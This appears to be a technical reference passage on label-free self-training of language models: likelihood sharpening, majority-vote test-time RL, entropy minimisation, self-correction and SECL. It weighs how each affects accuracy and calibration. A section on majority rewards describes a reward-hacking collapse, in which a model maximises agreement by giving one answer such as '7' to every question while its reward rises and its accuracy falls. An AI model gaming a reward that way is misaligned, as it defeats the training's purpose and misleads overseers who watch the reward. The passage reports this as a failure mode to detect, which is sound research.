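Reinforcement learning can avoid much of this noise. GRPO compares each reward with the average of its group, so the update is zero when every response gets the same reward. In the paper's experiments with real rewards, methods that subtract such a baseline also slowed the loss of entropy.

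### Rewarding the most probable responses

Selecting responses by their own probability replaces this random drift with a steady push. Let $\pi(y)$ be the starting model's probability of response $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the trained model's. Suppose the reward is $\log\pi(y)$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$\sum_y q(y)\log\pi(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} .$$

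The probabilities must add up to 1, so we add a multiplier $\lambda$ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ to zero:

$$\log\pi(y) - \beta\log\frac{q(y)}{\pi(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0 .$$

Solving for $q$ gives the formula from the start of this reference:

$$q(y) \propto \pi(y)^{\,1+1/\beta} .$$

With $\beta = 1/3$ the power is 4, and a 60/40 split becomes 84/16. If a second round starts from the trained model, the powers multiply to 16 and the split becomes 99.8/0.2. An initially calibrated model whose top answers stay the same would be overconfident by 0.24 after the first round and by almost 0.40 after the second.

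Accuracy can still improve, because the most probable whole response may differ from the one produced by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step. Suppose a model starts its response with "First" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. After "First", three continuations are equally likely, so each of those responses has a probability of 0.20. After "Let", one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding starts with "First", so it never produces the 0.36 response. Raising the probability of each whole response to the power 4 gives that response 78% of the total.

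This can change the model's answer as well as its wording. If all three "First" responses lead to the same answer, support for that answer falls from 60% before training to 22% afterwards. The change helps if probable responses tend to be right, and hurts if the model has one fluent, standard way of getting the question wrong.

Audrey Huang and colleagues, whose 2024 paper set out this account of sharpening, prove that greedy decoding finds the most probable response once that response has a probability above one half. Each word of the response must then also have a probability above one half, given the words before it, so greedy decoding always picks it. Training therefore doesn't need to raise the response's probability to one for greedy decoding to find it.

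The hard part is finding the most probable response. If its probability is 2%, a set of 50 samples will miss it 36% of the time. For any training method that can only sample responses and look up their probabilities, the number of samples needed in the worst case provably grows with the average of one divided by the probability of the most probable response.

In their training experiment, they drew 50 responses to each question and fine-tuned the model on the most probable one. The table gives the relative gain in accuracy of random draws from the trained model over greedy decoding from the original.

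| Model | Task | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi3.5-Mini | MATH, harder mathematics problems | 19.2% ± 2.4 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | ProntoQA, yes/no logic questions | 12.5% ± 1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% ± 5.6 |
| Phi3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% ± 0.6 |

Greedy decoding is a hard baseline to beat because it already removes most of the randomness that makes single samples inaccurate. The gains in the first two rows are therefore good evidence that a model can improve using only its own probabilities. They are probably overstated, though, because Audrey Huang and colleagues chose pairs of models and tasks that had looked promising without training, and reported the best checkpoint of each run, which can only be identified with an answer key. Mistral-7B got much worse at first and spent about 90% of its training recovering.

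The sharpening study measured accuracy and likelihood but not calibration. It defines a fully sharpened model as one that puts nearly all its probability on its most probable response to almost every question. Such a model's confidence would be warranted only if nearly all of those responses were right.

Later work disagrees, as described earlier, about how far sharpening can match reinforcement learning with a verifier. A more recent method lowers the probability of unlikely tokens instead of raising the probability of likely responses. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) found that student models learning from a teacher model gained about as much when the researchers replaced the teacher's judgments with one fixed penalty. Most of the learning came from suppressing tokens that already had low probability under the student model. The paper's method, which needs no teacher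 or labels, applies a stronger penalty where the model is less certain and spreads the freed probability evenly over the most likely tokens.

On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, this raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy over 32 attempts from about 13% to about 49%. The chance of at least one success in 32 attempts more than doubled on all three benchmarks. Uniform sharpening would be unlikely to produce that, since it makes rare right answers rarer. A likelier explanation, given earlier for reinforcement learning, is that making each step a little more reliable can greatly raise the success rate of a long solution. Gains this large could justify a large increase in the model's confidence, but a calibration test would be needed to show that they did.

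### Rewarding the majority answer

The probability of a response also depends on its wording and length, which have little to do with whether the answer is right. Counting how often each final answer appears avoids this problem. Audrey Huang and colleagues tested both ways of choosing among a model's samples, without any training, and the gains were generally larger with the majority answer than with the probability of the whole response.

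In *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, Zuo and colleagues base the reward on a majority vote. The model trains on the test questions without their answers. It samples many responses to each question, and the most common answer becomes a provisional label. Responses that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Zuo and colleagues report that the trained model can beat the majority vote that supplied its labels and comes close to a model trained on the same questions with the correct answers.

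The reward always favours the model's most common answer, so training on one question alone would not explain how the model corrects a wrong majority answer. The improvement probably comes from methods that questions share. If the majority is right on most questions that need a certain technique, training strengthens that technique, and the model may then get right some related questions on which the majority had been wrong. If the majority is mostly wrong, training can spread a mistaken method in the same way.

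*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes labels that depend on the luck of the sample, and might change if the model tried again, from errors that nobody can generally identify or correct without outside supervision. A question with two possible answers shows the difference:

| Chance that one sample is right | Majority wrong with 15 samples | Majority wrong with 63 samples |
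|---|---|---|
| 60% | 21% | about 5% |
| 40% | 79% | about 95% |

Drawing more samples mostly fixes the label in the first row but makes it worse in the second, because there the model actually favours the wrong answer, and a larger sample reveals that preference more reliably.

Even if the right answer starts as the most common one among the samples, it can lose that lead during training. An unlucky batch can put a wrong answer ahead, or updates on other questions can shift the balance. Training then rewards the wrong answer, and the right one becomes rarer until no sample contains it. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem with TTRL-Guard, a method that tracks two numbers for each question and intervenes in training. The match rate is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, and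 the flip rate is how often the most common answer changed over recent steps.

The match rate and flip rate need no labels and can detect instability, but the match rate only measures confidence as agreement between samples. Once the model has settled on an answer to a question, the match rate is 1 and the flip rate is 0 whether or not that answer is correct, and the samples contain nothing that could correct a mistake.

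Other proposals try to use more information from the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a majority label discards the margin, since a 6–4 vote and a 10–0 vote produce the same label. The criticism is fair, but the supporting theorem is weak. It shows that the majority reward carries no more information about correctness than the response itself does. When each response is either right or wrong, the same bound holds for every reward, including a perfect verifier.

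Keeping the margin of the vote doesn't remove the underlying problem either. Suppose the reward for an answer were its share of the vote, 0.6 or 0.4 instead of 1 or 0. Training would favor the majority answer less strongly, but the model would still get the most reward by always giving that answer, and the answer's share would grow as training went on.

*MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most later methods still depend on how often the model gives an answer, and it studies tasks with several right answers, where that signal is plainly unsuitable. In the earlier example of a model that names the four primes below 10 equally often, chance decides which one wins the vote. The other three get no reward although they are right, so the model loses variety without gaining accuracy.

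A model can also maximize a majority reward by giving the same answer to every question. If it always answers "7", it agrees with itself perfectly and earns the full reward every time. Any sensible starting model is far from this behaviour, so early training mostly strengthens answers with some merit. But a unanimous answer earns the same reward whether it is right or meaningless, so long training could end there. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* reports that earlier research has documented failures and collapses in TTRL. Reward and agreement are poor warnings of this kind of collapse, because both can keep rising while accuracy falls. Checking accuracy on a few hundred labelled questions during training would reveal it.

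The effect of majority rewards on calibration depends on how much accuracy rises as the model's samples come to agree. If a calibrated model with a 60/40 split becomes unanimous but keeps its top answers, it is still right 60% of the time, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. In the experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, majority accuracy rose to 85.2%. If that model had become unanimous, it would have been overconfident by about 15 points. Its calibration could then be better or worse than before training, depending on how much its samples agreed at the start.

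### Minimising entropy directly

Some training methods reward low entropy directly instead of using a vote. The reward for a response is its log probability under the current model, so the average reward is the negative of the entropy. This is a form of likelihood sharpening in which the model that scores the responses changes during training. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, sharpening continues until one response has all the probability, rather than stopping at some finite power of the starting model's distribution.

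For two answers, let $p$ be the probability of the leading one and $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log odds. Lowering entropy by gradient descent on $z$ changes it at a rate proportional to

$$z\,p\,(1-p),$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is above one half. The lead always grows, and correctness appears nowhere in the formula.

Lower entropy may nevertheless come with higher accuracy, because right and wrong responses differ in how varied they are. If $\rho$ is the chance that a response is right, and $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the entropies among right and wrong responses, Yanxing Huang and colleagues split the total into

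$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^+ + (1-\rho)H^-,$$

where $h(\rho)$ is the entropy of a single right/wrong outcome, at most 1 bit. In their runs on mathematics problems, entropy was usually several times higher among wrong responses than among right ones. Suppose it is 50 bits for right responses and 150 for wrong ones. Raising accuracy from 40% to 70% then lowers total entropy from 111 to 81 bits, although neither group has become less varied.

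A model can lower its entropy by being right more often, by repeating one wrong response, or by writing less, since shorter texts usually have less entropy. Rewarding low entropy can therefore favour short responses that skip the reasoning, as selection by likelihood sometimes did. How training lowers entropy depends on the starting model and on how long training lasts, so we can't identify the cause from the final entropy.

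### Repeated self-correction

Liangjie Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *Beyond Accuracy* whether self-improvement makes models overconfident. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects, to test Llama-2-7B-chat and a Llama model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In each round, the model commented on its previous answer and then revised it. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose over the rounds, and high-confidence answers were less accurate by the fifth round than in the first.

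In most of the experiment, the researchers changed the prompt without training the model, although people often have this kind of result in mind when they say that self-training causes overconfidence. After the first round, the prompt contained the model's earlier answer and its comments on that answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models give higher confidence to answers that appear to be their own, so this set-up alone could raise confidence.

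One part of the experiment trained models on an existing dataset of corrections prepared by other researchers. The fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 had higher accuracy and lower ECE than plain prompting. For the reasoning model, the fine-tuned version that answered without written reasoning had the lowest accuracy of all the variants and one of the highest ECEs. Liangjie Huang and colleagues suggest that the dataset didn't suit a model that already reasoned well.

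The size of the calibration errors is another reason for caution. The researchers describe the worst ECE for Llama-2 as no higher than 0.7 and the reasoning model's as higher than that of Llama-2. A model can be overconfident by 0.7 only if it gets 30% or fewer of its answers right, and random guessing among four options gets 25%. If the values were that high, part of the error may come from how the models formatted their answers or how the researchers extracted confidence.

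They also tried combining self-correction with temperature scaling, which needs labelled data. According to the abstract, recalibrating after every round worked best, but according to the results and the conclusion, ECE was lowest when they recalibrated once, after all the rounds. The second version is easier to explain, since each new round can shift confidence again and undo an earlier adjustment.

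### Training on the model's own self-check

Training without labels can also reduce overconfidence. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, Strich and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SECL, which trains only the confidence a model states, not its answers. This stated confidence can differ from the confidence measured by asking the model a yes/no question about whether its answer is correct. If the yes/no self-check is more reliable, SECL can move the stated confidence closer to it.

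For each training question, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers and states its confidence on a ten-step scale.
2. A frozen copy of the original model judges whether that answer is true, and also judges several alternative answers. Comparing these judgments corrects for the tendency to call almost any answer true.
3. If the self-check and the stated confidence are more than one step apart, training moves the stated confidence part of the way, by at most 0.075. With a stated confidence of 0.90 and a self-check of 0.30, the target is 0.825.

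To save computation, the method trains only in bursts of 50 questions, which start when a change in output entropy suggests that a new kind of question has arrived. Because the self-check comes from a frozen copy of the model, the training signal can't drift as the model changes. Majority voting lacks this safeguard when each new vote comes from a model just updated on the previous vote.

Hedna and colleagues tested four small models on 2,000 questions each, covering grade-school mathematics, MMLU, school science and common misconceptions. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. The last column, calculated from the reported accuracies, shows the Brier score of a model that gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy.

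| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier score before | Brier score after | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.510 | 0.587 | 0.292 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.684 | 0.643 | 0.258 | 0.222 | 0.229 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.558 | 0.548 | 0.314 | 0.254 | 0.250 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.600 | 0.521 | 0.275 | 0.251 | 0.223 |

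ECE fell by 56–78%, far more than chance would explain with 2,000 questions. The Brier score also improved in every model. So a signal from the model's own outputs can improve calibration, even though it adds no information about which answers are right.

Most of the improvement seems to come from getting the average level of confidence right. AUROC fell in three of the four models, and for Phi it ended close to the chance level of 0.5. For Gemma and Phi, giving every answer the same confidence would have produced a better Brier score than the trained model did, although choosing that constant requires knowing the model's accuracy, and SECL had to get near the right level without that information. Users who want to know which answers to check would do better with the self-check itself, which had an AUROC between 0.650 and 0.718. It takes more compute, because the model has to judge several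 answers to every question.

The result also depends on the order of the questions. When Hedna and colleagues presented the four subjects in reverse order, ECE still fell in every model, but by only 16% for the larger Llama and by 31% to 60% for the others.

The claim that the method needs no labels is a little too strong. The self-check uses a temperature for each model, which the researchers fixed after preliminary runs. The temperatures they chose have the lowest ECE among those they list, and ECE can't be calculated without correct answers. For the smaller Llama, the self-check's ECE was 0.065 at the chosen temperature and 0.247 at the worst one, compared with 0.170 for the model's stated confidence before training. The researchers also picked four models whose self-check was better calibrated than their stated confidence. In a fifth, Qwen 2.5 (3B), the self-check was worse at every temperature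 they tried, and the method brought no improvement.

Hedna and colleagues also replaced the self-check with agreement among ten samples and kept the rest of the method the same. For the smaller Llama, ECE rose to 0.432, two and a half times its value before training and about what a model with 57% accuracy would get by claiming certainty every time. They attribute this to training, which they say faithfully copied the overconfidence of the agreement signal. But when they used agreement directly as a measure of confidence for the same model, its ECE was only 0.093, so copying can't be the whole explanation. That low ECE would have made agreement look like a reasonable training target, and only testing the trained model against correct answers exposed the problem.
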